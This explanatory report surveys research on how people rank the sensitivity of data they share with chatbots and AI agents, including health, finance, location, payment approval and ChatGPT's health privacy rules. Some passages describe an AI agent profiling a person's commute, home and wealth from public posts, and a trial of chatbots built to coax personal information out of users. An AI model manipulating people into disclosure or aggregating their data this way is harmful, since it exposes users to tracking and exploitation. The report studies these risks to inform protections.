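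Academics leave an unusually large trail online, so the researchers repeated the test on 30 volunteers with more varied backgrounds, using a different model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The agent found an average of 68 valid facts per person in about six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of what it reported. One volunteer had posted about cafés and restaurants on a public account. None of the posts was sensitive on its own, but the agent used their places and times to work out the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough wealth bracket.

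In a separate survey by Chen and colleagues, 60 people rated how invasive it would be for a stranger to have different kinds of information about them. They rated conclusions drawn from several sources as more invasive than facts inferred from a single text, and those as more invasive than plain identifiers such as an email address. This nearly reverses the usual ranking, in which identifiers come near the top and everyday habits near the bottom. People seem to recognise the danger of combined data when someone describes it, but not when they are asked only about "hobbies" or "lifestyle".

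People are also less comfortable sharing more detailed data. Only a third of the service users surveyed by Zufferey and colleagues were at least moderately worried about a chatbot having data on their lifestyle and habits, but 41% said they would be "not at all comfortable" sharing a detailed schedule of their activities, as did 60% of non-users. Among service users, 86% said the same about their home address, compared with 32% for their town. A detailed schedule can be used to track a person as well as to learn their habits, and an assistant with calendar access has one.

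Location came third in the same survey, so it is hardly underrated. People probably do underrate other data that can reveal where they are, such as calendars, photos, restaurant bookings and browsing history. Until recently, a thief with millions of stolen messages had to search for obviously valuable details such as card numbers, because reading everything would have taken too long. A language model can now read a person's whole chat history cheaply and summarise what is worth exploiting. No published study has measured how often criminals do this with leaked assistant data.

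### The case for worrying about common harms

People who rank card numbers as the most sensitive data may be judging the odds well. Millions of Americans have an account misused each year, and many people know someone it has happened to. Blackmail over therapy notes is rare, which is why it makes the news. People have limited attention for privacy, so it is sensible to focus on the likeliest problem.

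Leaving out a card number also makes no difference in most conversations, while leaving out symptoms makes the advice worse. Someone can therefore reasonably guard their bank details strictly and talk freely about their health, even if they know a health leak would hurt more.

An accurate inference about someone does not always harm them. Most people whose phone reveals that they like sports betting will see more betting adverts, which are a nuisance for some and a danger for someone trying to quit. Card fraud may cost its victims little partly because people are careful. If they became careless with card numbers because banks usually refund the money, fraud would rise and everyone would pay for it through fees and prices.

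This argument works best for the average person over a short period. It works less well for people with unusual risks, such as someone with a stalker or a stigmatised illness, who are more likely to suffer harms that are rare overall. It also relies on knowing which harms are common, and the counts are biased towards harms that victims notice. Card fraud appears on a bank statement, so victims see it and report it. An applicant who loses a job or an insurance offer because of an inferred illness gets only a polite rejection and has nothing to report.

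## How do people's answers change with who asks, why and under what safeguards?

Contextual integrity predicts that people's answers depend on who will receive the data, for what purpose and on what terms. Lee and colleagues found this in a survey about a head-worn computer, where far more people were very upset when an app shared a medical condition with their friends than when it sent the information only to its own server. Researchers have since varied the same kinds of detail for chatbots and agents, with less predictable results.

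### Passing chat records to an outsider

The ChatGPT users surveyed by Tran and colleagues each read 30 vignettes in which an outsider received their conversations. All 30 followed one template, in which the researchers varied seven details at random:

- the recipient (a big tech company, a hospital, a government agency, an insurance company, a charitable foundation, or a university researcher in computer science or social science);
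- the recipient's country (the US, the EU or China);
- the purpose, such as training AI models, personalising advertising or fighting terrorism;
- the topic (all conversations, or only those about work, social life, health, or legal and ethical questions);
- whether anyone had asked the user for consent, merely informed them, or done neither;
- whether the conversations were anonymous;
- whether software had removed identifying details.

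Respondents rated each use from 0 to 100 on how appropriate it was and how much it would concern them. The 9,000 ratings on each scale were enough to estimate the effect of each detail while the other six varied.

The recipient, country, purpose and topic made no significant difference to people's answers. People found it about as appropriate for an insurance company or a tech company to have their chats as for a hospital. Some of the published appropriateness figures for country repeat those for recipients, probably by mistake, but the separate figures for concern also show no effect of country.

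The safeguards did matter:

| Change to the vignette | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody told the user about the collection, instead of asking for consent | −4.15 | +2.42 |
| Identifying details left in, instead of removed | −2.03 | +2.33 |
| Conversations not anonymous | −1.36 | +1.12 (not significant) |
| User informed, instead of asked for consent | −0.37 (not significant) | +0.23 (not significant) |

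These effects are small. The largest is about an eighth of the standard deviation of individual appropriateness ratings, which was 31 points. Across all the vignettes, concern averaged 67.3 and appropriateness 37.6. People disliked the idea with or without safeguards. The model's reference vignette, which has every safeguard in place and a US hospital as the recipient, scores only 41.4 for appropriateness, and removing all three safeguards lowers that to 33.8.

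The researchers conclude that being asked in advance matters most to people, but their figures fit a dislike of secrecy better. Respondents rated informing people without asking them almost the same as asking them, and the vignettes left out whether the user had agreed.

The recipient had no effect in the chatbot vignettes, unlike in the wearable device survey, but the two studies used different recipients. In the wearable survey, Lee and colleagues compared a server with friends, work contacts and the public. Every recipient in the chatbot vignettes was an organisation or a researcher the user had presumably never met. People may care a great deal whether someone they know learns a fact about them, and much less which institution does.

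### Why health chats looked no worse than work chats

The result for topic is harder to explain. Respondents rated sharing their health conversations about half a point less appropriate and 0.4 points more concerning than sharing their work conversations, neither of which is a real difference. Yet 68% of the same people called the state of their health highly sensitive.

The margin of error for each topic is just under two points, so the researchers could have missed a small penalty for health, but not a large one. People also hadn't run out of room on the scale, because their ratings varied widely and the safeguards still changed them.

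Some respondents may have skimmed, since thirty nearly identical paragraphs are tiring to read and the median respondent finished the entire survey in 17 and a half minutes. In a pilot, the researchers made people spend at least five seconds on each vignette, but dropped the rule because it lengthened the survey and participants liked it less. The three details that had an effect were also the last three sentences of the template, just before the ratings. Shuffling the details would show whether position matters.

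Alternatively, people may fear health records mainly when the records identify them. Half of the vignettes described the conversations as anonymous and, independently, half said that identifying details had been removed. The researchers reported the effect of topic only as an average over all versions. If a four-point health penalty applied only when both protections were missing, as in a quarter of the vignettes, the average penalty would be one point. Anyone could check this with the public data.

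The wording may also have affected the answers. "Personal health and wellness" covers questions about both stretching and chemotherapy, and 53% of respondents didn't report using ChatGPT for health advice, so many had no such conversation to think of. Zufferey and colleagues found that people are more cautious when a question is specific. Among people who used only online chatbots, 65.3% were at most slightly worried about a chatbot service having data on their political views, but only 19.6% were very or extremely comfortable sharing a list of their votes.

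Skimming and missing names seem the most plausible of these explanations, and so the best to test first. Until they are tested, the vignettes are weak evidence that people don't care which topics of information leave a chatbot, especially since people do care about topic in nearly every other survey.

### An address, a town or a country

People object partly to how precise the data is. Zufferey and colleagues asked respondents how comfortable they would be sharing the same fact with a chatbot at several levels of detail. The table shows the share who were "not at all comfortable" sharing where they live.

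| Detail | Users of online chatbots only | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Exact address | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Town | 31.9% | 36.4% |
| County or region | 10.9% | 20.7% |
| Country | under 10% | under 10% |

People were also more comfortable sharing other facts in less detail. Among users of online chatbots, 42.0% were not at all comfortable sharing their date of birth, 18.1% their year of birth and fewer than 10% the decade. For hobbies, the figure was 41.3% for a detailed schedule, 23.2% for the type and day of each activity, and under 10% for favourite types of activity. For politics, it was 36.2% for a list of votes and 13.0% for a position on the political spectrum.

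Respondents rated all the versions of a fact, which invited them to compare and probably exaggerated the differences between their ratings. But the 54-point drop from an address to a town is too large to come from that alone, so a single rating for "location" or "home" depends heavily on which version a respondent has in mind. An assistant often doesn't need the most sensitive version. It can forecast the weather from the name of a town, though it needs the full address to send a parcel.

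Users and non-users also gave nearly the same answer about an exact address, although non-users had been more worried about chatbots having location data in general. The groups seem to differ less when the question is concrete.

### Access in return for a reward

Rewards, like safeguards, can make access more acceptable. When Tran and colleagues offered better personalisation or a $200-a-month subscription in return, people were willing to give access to their chat history but not to their search history, device or email.

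Only chat history scored above neutral, and the chatbot's provider already has that. For everything else, people would have been opening up new data.

The researchers infer that $200 in value isn't enough to persuade people to give an agent unrestricted access. That inference is too strong, because a $200 subscription isn't worth $200 to everyone. Nearly three-quarters of respondents used the free version of ChatGPT, and about 2% paid for the $200 top tier. A $200 cash offer might have had a different result.

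They also asked about other services using people's chat history. Respondents were close to neutral (50) about its use to improve search results (47.7) and product recommendations (46.9), but unwilling to let it be used to moderate their social media (32.6) or make their posts more popular (26.6). Answers here differed by up to 21 points depending on the purpose, while those for the eight purposes in the vignettes differed by less than two. This again suggests that some vignette readers missed the purpose, since a short question about one use is easier to take in than a paragraph with seven details.

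### Access for a task

People answer differently when an assistant needs the data for something they have asked it to do. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected valid responses from 203 of the 205 Americans they recruited. Participants imagined training a futuristic personal assistant that had to pass data to outside tools to carry out requests, such as retrieving someone's tax details. For each item of data, they chose "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share".

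The 65 requests written for the study covered eight areas of life and 142 types of data, from film preferences to passport numbers. Each participant answered 20 permission questions. The table shows the average share of decisions at each extreme for data the task needed.

| Area | Always share | Never share |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% |
| Smart home | 41.6% | 9.3% |
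| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% |
| Work and productivity | 30.8% | 8.6% |
| Social | 30.4% | 8.1% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% |

Participants gave permission more readily for health than for anything except entertainment, although most sensitivity rankings place health data near the top. They gave permanent permission in 54.0% of decisions about a hospital booking tool, against 32.2% for Amazon. These participants were American, and they shared health data freely once a task needed it. This supports the explanation that British chatbot users were readier to share medical data than Americans because Malki and colleagues had told the British users to assume the data was relevant.

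Participants were still cautious about finance, but this usually meant wanting to decide each time. For a banking tool, they chose "always share" in 24.8% of decisions and a one-time yes in another 50.6%, granting about three-quarters of requests. In the British survey, by contrast, almost nobody would share banking information with a chatbot, though the comparison is loose because a banking tool also handles harmless items such as savings goals. Among the ten participants whose answers varied most, Wu and colleagues found some who often refused to share Social Security numbers, bank account numbers and logins in financial tasks but allowed their tax filing status, savings goals or payment notes. The chatbot surveys show the same split between credentials and behaviour.

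Participants often withheld some items that the researchers judged necessary for the task: a child's name 65.1% of the time, work information 57.4%, passport information 54.0% and a Social Security number 46.3%. Almost everyone shared meeting details.

A child's name ranked above a Social Security number, which is unusual because the number tops nearly every American ranking. The task probably explains why. People know that a tax form requires the number, but it's less obvious why an assistant needs a child's name, and the researchers note that a made-up one would often work just as well. The result also fits chatbot users' reluctance to share information about their family.

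### When the assistant asks for too much

In five of Wu and colleagues' 20 permission questions, the assistant requested data the task did not need as well as data it did. In those five questions, 74.4% of participants chose "always share" at least once, compared with 82.8% in the other 15. Elsewhere, the paper reports what looks like the 82.8% figure as 95.1%, without explaining the difference.

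The 83% and 74% figures come from different sets of questions, and participants had fewer chances to choose "always share" in the smaller set. The share would probably have fallen even if the assistant had asked for nothing unnecessary, so the fall isn't clear evidence that participants lost trust after a mistake.

The refusal figures are better evidence. The share of participants who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8%, even though there were fewer questions. Many participants evidently noticed the unnecessary items and refused to share them.

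Participants also said which data they thought a task required. They sometimes wrongly believed that an item was necessary, and in those cases they shared it about 78% of the time. When they correctly judged an item unnecessary, they still shared it in 37.6% of cases. Only 3.0% of participants never shared more than a task required. People may be less careful in ordinary use, because all participants had answered questions about privacy beforehand and every permission question warned that the assistant might collect too much. The requests were also imaginary, so participants had nothing of their own at stake.

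### Letting an agent pay

The chatbot surveys didn't cover letting an agent spend money. Most polls on the subject come from companies that sell payment, fraud prevention or marketing services, and their results depend a lot on the question asked.

In a survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, a fraud prevention company, half were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card details to complete a purchase they had requested (Bacudo, 2026, *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*). The share fell from 65% among baby boomers to 52% in Generation X and 34% among millennials, but was 47% in Generation Z. In the same survey, 68% said they used an AI agent at least weekly for a personal task, but many were probably thinking of chatbots, since agents reached ordinary consumers only recently.

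Visa reports that 23% of US consumers trust generative AI to handle payments for them, but 61% do when Visa secures the transaction. The Harris Poll ran the survey for Visa in May 2026, with 2,065 respondents according to *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments* (Bacudo, 2026). The difference is large, unlike the effect of recipient in the chatbot vignettes, but it may not be due to Visa's name alone, because the second question also offers a safeguard. Visa also has an obvious interest in the answer. Other Visa research, reported by The Paypers, found a much smaller gap, with 36% trusting AI agents backed by a bank, 35% trusting those backed by a payment network and 28% trusting independent ones.

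The polls differ most on approval. In the research covered by The Paypers, 60% said they would not let an agent spend any amount without their prior approval. In a survey by the marketing agency Croud, 69% would let AI buy something without approving the individual transaction, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). Both results can't be true of the same public unless the wording strongly affected the answers. "Any amount" may make people think of large losses, while "something" may make them think of small household purchases, and Croud found that people trusted AI most with routine purchases.

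YouGov, a polling company, asked a more neutral question in a survey of 1,000 Americans made with an outside guest, Michael Nevski. In that survey, 42% said they were very or somewhat likely to let AI make purchases on their behalf, and 58% said they were unlikely to. The question didn't mention cards or approval, so people who said they were likely could have been thinking of anything from a weekly grocery order to unrestricted purchases.

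People seem consistently more willing to let an AI agent search for products than pay for them. Visa (2026) found that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but fewer than four in ten would give it access to their saved payment credentials. PYMNTS's *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying*, which appears to cover the same survey of 5,241 consumers, reports that people also want to approve purchases and be able to cancel or reverse them. An independent survey reported in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found a similar preference outside shopping, with people more willing to accept AI as a helper than to let it decide alone in some high-stakes decisions.

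### Whether approval works

Approval protects people only if they notice what they are approving. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Autonomy Matters* with 450 Americans and a working agent. Each participant first gave the researchers three harmless facts about themselves and three that they didn't want the others in a group chat to know, such as a difficulty at work. The agent then spoke for them in that chat, either a weekly meeting with two colleagues or a holiday discussion with two relatives. Software played the colleagues and relatives.

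The researchers divided participants into nine groups of 50, varying what information the agent had and how freely it could act. The agent had all six facts, only the three harmless ones, or none. Some participants had to approve or edit every message, while others could only watch. For the rest, the agent sent ordinary messages by itself but stopped for approval when a separate program flagged something as sensitive.

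Participants then rated their privacy concern, trust and willingness to use the agent on seven-point scales. Among those who approved every message, keeping the secrets from the agent, rather than letting it know everything, lowered concern by 1.39 points and raised trust by 0.88 and willingness by 1.10. An agent that knew nothing lowered concern even more, by 2.07 points, but had a slightly smaller effect on willingness.

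A change of 1.39 points is nearly a quarter of the scale, while removing the identifying details from the chatbot vignettes moved ratings by about a fiftieth of their scale. The studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but watching an agent give away a secret you have just typed in is probably more upsetting than reading that a stranger has your chats.

The effect of autonomy was less obvious. When the agent knew the secrets, people who approved only flagged messages were less concerned (by 0.79 points) and more trusting (by 0.49) than people who approved everything. Participants also reported feeling more in control when the agent asked only about flagged messages, although they actually had less control. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests tire people out, while a request at a risky moment feels useful. Full autonomy made no significant difference to concern or trust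 compared with approving everything.

Selective approval did not have the same benefit when the agent had no secrets to reveal. The model's estimates imply almost no change in concern when the agent knew only the harmless facts, and concern about one point higher than when people approved every message if the agent knew nothing. Perhaps an agent that promises to stop before sending anything sensitive makes people wonder what sensitive information it has.

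All 150 people whose agent knew everything had at least one of their own secrets revealed in its messages, but only 94 (63%) said afterwards that the messages contained anything sensitive. The rest had either overlooked something they had marked as private minutes earlier or no longer thought it mattered. Of the 65 who noticed and could edit the messages, 58 removed at least one sensitive item.

The researchers argue that selective approval also helps people notice leaks, but the evidence is thin. In groups of 50, 34 people with selective approval noticed leaks, compared with 31 who approved every message and 29 who could only watch. Differences this small could easily be chance, and the researchers' statistical model found no significant effect of selective approval on whether people thought the messages contained sensitive information.

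Of the 50 people who read and approved every message, 19 still didn't report a leak. They may have been less watchful because no real colleague or relative was in the chat. Selective approval also depends on the program that flags messages, and the study's results exclude some of that program's failures. The researchers replaced 14 participants for whom it had failed, including 11 who had a secret in their messages but never received a correct warning. Customers of a commercial agent would be exposed to such failures.

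## Why do people share data they call sensitive?

Most of the findings so far concern what people say they would do with their data. Fewer surveys ask what people have done, and these surveys show that people follow their own rankings for some kinds of data but not others. Hardly anyone has given a chatbot a password, but most users in one survey had shared something about their physical health with a chatbot.

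### Where conduct matches the rankings

That survey is by Zufferey and colleagues. For people who used only online chatbots, the table compares how worried they were about a chatbot service having each type of data with whether they had ever shared that type.

| Type of data | At least moderately worried | Have shared it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Account credentials | over 90% | 8% |
| Wealth | 74% | 38% |
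| Family life and relationships | 57% | 49% |
| Sexual and dating activities | 55% | 32% |
| Mental health | 50% | 46% |
| Physical health | 49% | 61% |
| Political views | 35% | 48% |
| Lifestyle and habits | 33% | 75% |
| Religion | 19% | 38% |

People call credentials sensitive, and 92% had never shared them. More people had shared medical data. Only 39.1% had never shared anything about their physical health, and 54.3% had never shared anything about their mental health.

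In the rest of the table, worry doesn't predict sharing well. As many people had told a chatbot about their wealth as about their religion, although nearly four times as many worried about wealth data. Few people need to mention their religion to get help with a recipe or a cover letter, and Zufferey and colleagues warn that "never shared" may only mean that the subject didn't come up.

The totals also don't show how many of the worried people shared data. If 49% worried about physical health data and 61% had shared some, between 10% and 49% did both. The same arithmetic gives a minimum of 15% for the survey by Tran and colleagues, where 68% called the state of their health highly sensitive and 47% had used ChatGPT for health or wellness advice. In that survey, 35% had discussed personal finances and 27% had sought mental health support. These figures cover the topics people discussed, which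 may not have involved disclosing personal data. For example, someone can ask how a mortgage works without revealing their salary.

Some people disclose a lot in real conversations. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, read 200 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection created by users of a browser extension, who often didn't expect strangers to see it. They found many kinds of identifying data, including other people's. The researchers deliberately picked more conversations in which software had detected a lot of personal data, so the sample shows what people disclose but not how often.

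### Sharing medical data

In June 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. Of these users, 29% would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too or not at all comfortable.

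One in five American adults, or about 59% of the health users, had a chatbot help them understand lab results. That is twice the share who would be extremely or very comfortable sharing health information. Some may have asked what a term meant without entering their own numbers, but it is hard to get much help with a test result without revealing it. Half of the survey's 1,919 chatbot users had used one to work out what was causing symptoms, according to the detailed results from Pew Research Center (2026).

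The clearest evidence that people share data despite worrying about its privacy comes from an early 2026 survey by KFF, a US health policy research organisation. It found that 41% of people who used AI for health information had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. Of those who had, 65% were concerned about its privacy, compared with 77% of the public as a whole.

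Older people are more cautious about sharing documents. AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, surveyed 1,031 adults in that age group in February 2026. Among those who used AI, 41% had asked it a health question, but only 11% had shared health documents such as test results or insurance statements, and 4% had connected their medical records or wellness apps. Of all respondents, including those who didn't use AI, 69% were not comfortable sharing health information or documents with an AI tool made for health.

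AARP's 11% and KFF's 41% differ partly because AARP counted all AI users, while KFF counted only those who used AI for health. Among the older people in AARP's survey who asked AI a health question, about 27% had shared a document with it, assuming that everyone who shared one had also asked such a question. Age and question wording may explain the rest of the gap. AARP's figures also suggest that people act more in line with their stated discomfort when they would reveal more at once. Many will describe a symptom to AI, few will upload a file, and very few will give it access to their whole medical record.

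### Few precautions

People who share sensitive data could still limit what happens to it, but most do little. Malki and colleagues asked British chatbot users which of eight precautions they had taken, and on average they had taken 1.4. The most common were deleting chat history (31.3%) and removing sensitive information from prompts (27.0%). Only 15 people (7.1%) had opted out of having their chats used to train AI models.

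Even the average of 1.4 may be too high. Nearly a quarter of respondents said they had read the privacy policy, but an earlier British study that Malki and colleagues cite found that fewer than 1% of people clicked on one. Respondents may have counted FAQs or short summaries as the policy.

However, the low opt-out rate is weak evidence of how much people value privacy. Only 28.9% of respondents knew they could opt out. Most had little concern about training, so allowing it was consistent with their views.

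### The privacy paradox

People express strong preferences for privacy in surveys, then give away personal data for small rewards. Researchers call this the "privacy paradox", and many observers have concluded from it that people don't really value privacy. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) attributes the behaviour to constraint rather than indifference, because people can't make sound decisions when they don't know how companies will use their data or what harm might follow.

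People's reasons for sharing sensitive data matter for policy. The case for restricting companies is stronger if people share because they lack information or alternatives than if they don't mind sharing.

### Is sharing a fair trade?

The simplest explanation is that people weigh the benefit of sharing against the risk, which researchers call the "privacy calculus", and decide that the benefit is greater. This fits one group in a study by Zufferey and colleagues well, the 122 people who used online chatbots and also ran a language model on their own computer. Half of them gave privacy as a reason for running their own model, yet 80% had told an online service something about their mental health, compared with 46% of those who used only online services.

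Zufferey and colleagues found no significant difference in worry between people who ran their own model and those who didn't, so lower worry doesn't explain the difference in sharing. But 40% of people who used both their own model and online chatbots had turned to the chatbots for emotional support, compared with 12% of online-only users. People who wanted more kinds of help shared more data to get it. Most users also value the help, with 95% of health users in Pew's survey finding the information at least somewhat helpful.

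Trading personal data for a useful answer is only fair if people can realistically refuse. In interviews by Zhang, Yao and colleagues with 19 ChatGPT users, many thought they could not both complete their task and protect their privacy. One respondent to the British survey tried hard to leave out personal information but found the answers "too generic". Only six respondents to that survey raised the problem, but no one was asked about it directly.

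The cost of a doctor's visit can also limit people's options, and those who can't pay may have nobody but a chatbot to tell about a symptom. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports a West Health and Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults. Among those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 27% said they didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they couldn't.

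A few people who share their feelings with chatbots care who receives them, and switch when they find a more private option that works. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health, found that several chose Anthropic's Claude over ChatGPT because of the privacy protections Anthropic stated at the time. Others used temporary chats or a service that didn't need an account.

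### What people don't know

People may also share because they misunderstand what happens to the data. In the British survey, 36.0% thought that opting out of training would remove what a model had already learned from their chats, but opting out only stops companies from using the data in future training. And 43% expected that if they deleted their chats, the model would lose what it had learned from them within days.

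Memory features also confuse users. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese users about systems that save details from chats and retrieve them later. Some thought that memories became part of the model's training data, while others believed that the assistant forgot everything when a conversation ended, which gave them little reason to withhold sensitive details.

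In AARP's survey, 57% of older adults were unsure who would have access to health information they entered into an AI tool. Thirty-four percent believed a tool's claim to be "HIPAA compliant" meant regulations would keep the data confidential, which AARP says is wrong.

Ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Tran and colleagues' respondents tended to doubt that their chats would stay private (their average agreement was 40, where 50 was neutral), but they used ChatGPT anyway. *Engagement-Optimized Care* found that people who knew more about how companies handle data weren't reliably more concerned or more careful. Ignorance is probably a better explanation for people's trust in the delete button than for their willingness to describe their symptoms.

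### Resignation

Some people know the risk, dislike it and share anyway because they think holding back is pointless. One British respondent said that "not using the app doesn't even protect you", and another justified sharing by saying their data was already "all over the Internet". Of the 151 people who gave usable answers to the open questions, 14 expressed this kind of cynicism or distrust.

That number doesn't measure how common resignation is, because Malki and colleagues asked about privacy challenges in general and people wrote whatever came to mind. Distrust also had opposite effects on people, making some respondents more careful about what they typed. Resigned and indifferent people may leave identical chat histories, so researchers have to ask them how they feel to tell them apart.

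### A listener that seems human

Chatbots' friendly, conversational replies may encourage people to share more. Zhang, Yao and colleagues saw users reveal more and more sensitive details as ChatGPT asked for them. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), one student described typing long accounts of fears that would be hard to share even with a close friend.

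That student's comment suggests another reason to confide in a chatbot, that it isn't a person. In Pew's survey, 18% of American adults had used a chatbot to get health information they were uncomfortable talking about. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) supports a mixture of the two reasons. People who saw AI as similar to humans in structure but not human had about 11 times the odds of disclosing deeply personal matters. If 10% of other people disclosed such things, 56% of this group would. The link could run both ways, as people who confide in a chatbot may come to see it differently.

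The British people surveyed by Belen-Saglam and colleagues saw no such advantage in a chatbot, perhaps because they were imagining a customer service tool.

### A trial of chatbots that ask for data

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how much a chatbot's behaviour affects disclosure. The researchers randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of 12 chatbots, which combined three language models with four ways of behaving. Some chatbots behaved as ordinary assistants, and the rest were designed to collect personal data in one of three ways. The first asked openly, the second gave help before asking, and the third did the same but also offered sympathy and reassurance. Participants learned the full purpose of the study only at the end, when they could withdraw their data.

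All three kinds of data-collecting chatbot obtained significantly more personal information than the ordinary one. More than 90% of the people who talked to them disclosed something, compared with 24% of people given a form asking for personal data in return for a more personalised chat. People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health conditions or income.

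The ordinary chatbot rarely asked for personal data, so much of the difference may come from people simply being asked. The other three designs asked about equally often, so comparing them gives better evidence of how the manner of asking matters. The sympathetic chatbot obtained less data than the other two, contrary to the idea that warmth makes people say more. But people thought it less of a privacy risk and trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot.

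People were also more honest with the sympathetic chatbot. The researchers checked answers against recruitment profiles and looked for obvious inventions, and confirmed that 40 people had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to one of the two blunter chatbots and only four to the sympathetic one. Counting disclosures therefore overstates how much accurate information the blunter chatbots collected. It also misses that people who felt pressed for data could protect themselves by lying.

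Because this trial assigned people to chatbots at random, the groups had similar attitudes to privacy, but they disclosed very different amounts. The difference must have come from the chatbots, so the amount a person reveals can't depend only on how much they value privacy.

### What conduct says about preferences

When someone tells a chatbot about their depression, it shows that they preferred telling it to going without its help, given what they believed and what else was available, but not that they accept everything the company might later do with the information. Under contextual integrity, sending symptoms to an assistant for advice and selling them to an advertiser are different flows of information, so a person can consistently accept the first and object to the second.

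Refusing to share data is also ambiguous evidence of how much people value privacy. People lose almost nothing by withholding passwords from chatbots, and the 92% who had never shared one might do so with an agent that needed a login to save them an hour of work. Someone who leaves out a symptom and accepts worse advice gives stronger evidence of valuing privacy, because they have given something up for it.

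People's behavior can still be evidence of how much they care about privacy. If someone calls their chats highly sensitive but never uses a free protective setting that they know about and understand, they are probably less concerned than they say. Few of the surveys establish all of these conditions for the same person.

A fairer test would offer a random half of an assistant's users a version that was just as good, cost the same and kept no record of their chats, with a plain explanation of the difference. Charging some of them a small fee would show how much they value the protection. If most of the people who discuss their diagnoses chose the private version, that would suggest they take few precautions today more because of the options they have than because of what they want.

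## How should the rankings shape privacy protections in assistants?

Few chatbot users change their privacy settings, and most of the British users Malki and colleagues surveyed didn't know that they could opt out of training. Most people therefore keep the company's default settings. A company can use a ranking to learn which data people would want those defaults to protect.

### The case for protection by category

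Under protection by category, an assistant handles the data people rank as most sensitive more strictly than other data. It can ask before using this data and get consent for one kind at a time, instead of relying on a single agreement that gives access to a whole inbox. The company can also delete the data sooner and promise not to use it for training models or advertising.

Earlier deletion would have limited both the Chat & Ask AI exposure and the Character.AI auction, because nobody can leak or sell data that a company has already deleted. Separate consent helps people notice what they are sharing. Someone who links an inbox may have delivery notices in mind, and a question about medical messages would remind them that the inbox contains those too.

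Different categories of data need different protections. Wu and colleagues' participants mostly wanted to decide on permission each time for a banking tool, but often gave a hospital booking tool permanent permission. A prompt before each use therefore suits a card number but mostly gets in the way of a health task. People's concerns about health data tend to be about how it is used later. Many of Malki and colleagues' respondents were concerned about a company selling insights from health chats to advertisers, so limits on later use probably matter more for medical data than prompts do.

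The case for privacy protections is weakest for training. Few of the same respondents were concerned about a company training its models on chats. Many more were concerned that a skilled user could make a chatbot output other people's data, perhaps without realizing that such training can make this possible.

Wu and colleagues also measured how much participants disagreed about each type of data, which helps show where a permission prompt is worthwhile. They used the standard deviation of yes-or-no decisions, which is close to 0 when everyone agrees and about 0.5 when people split evenly. It was 0.125 for music listening history, 0.178 for hobbies and 0.244 for diagnostic test results, but 0.482 for payment details and 0.498 for account credentials. An assistant that never asked about music would suit nearly everyone. Any fixed rule about credentials would go against the wishes of about half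 its users, so asking is the only default that works for both groups.

Some protections could apply equally to all data because they don't require the user's attention. Examples are deleting old data and keeping data out of advertising, although deletion makes an assistant less personal and advertising limits cost the company money. Privacy prompts have to be rationed because people can answer only so many before they stop reading them, and a sensitivity ranking is a reasonable basis for deciding when to show them.

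### What ChatGPT protects by category

ChatGPT has the clearest example of separate rules for one category of data, and those rules have changed a good deal within a year. When OpenAI launched a health feature in January 2026, it described the feature as a separate space and said it would not train its foundation models on conversations there (OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*). OpenAI made the same promise about files and memories in *What is ChatGPT Health*, a help page for that version.

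The current version lets users in the US connect medical records, Apple Health and Android's Health Connect, then ask about them anywhere in ChatGPT. OpenAI still says in its *Health Privacy Notice*, updated on 19 November 2026, that it does not train its foundation models on the synced data or use them to target adverts. But depending on the user's settings, it may train on conversations that refer to the data and on content derived from the data. People who object have to turn off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting.

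The same fact can have two levels of protection. OpenAI won't train on a hospital record that shows a high blood sugar reading, but if the user asks ChatGPT what the reading means, OpenAI may train on the question and the answer. OpenAI says this training will make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant, which may well be true, but few users are likely to notice the difference in protection.

In ChatGPT, conversations that use health data can now create memories that personalise later chats, though it does not create memories directly from the synced records. According to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, users who want the old separation now have to set up a project with its own memory. Chats from the earlier version stay in a project that keeps the old rules. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, had told The Record that the separation between health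 chats and other chats was crucial, especially as OpenAI explored advertising.

The permission settings don't treat medical data differently either. Users can choose "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" or "Allow all actions". Health follows the user's general setting for plugins, which defaults to "Allow low-risk actions". At this level ChatGPT approves low-risk actions automatically, while riskier ones may need confirmation or may not go ahead (OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*).

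OpenAI applies additional safeguards when ChatGPT is about to do something in another connected app that could disclose health information, such as sending a running partner a training plan based on Apple Health data. The safeguards check that the action matches the user's request, and ChatGPT may also ask the user to confirm. This follows contextual integrity more closely than a blanket rule about medical data would, because the protection depends on who receives the data and why.

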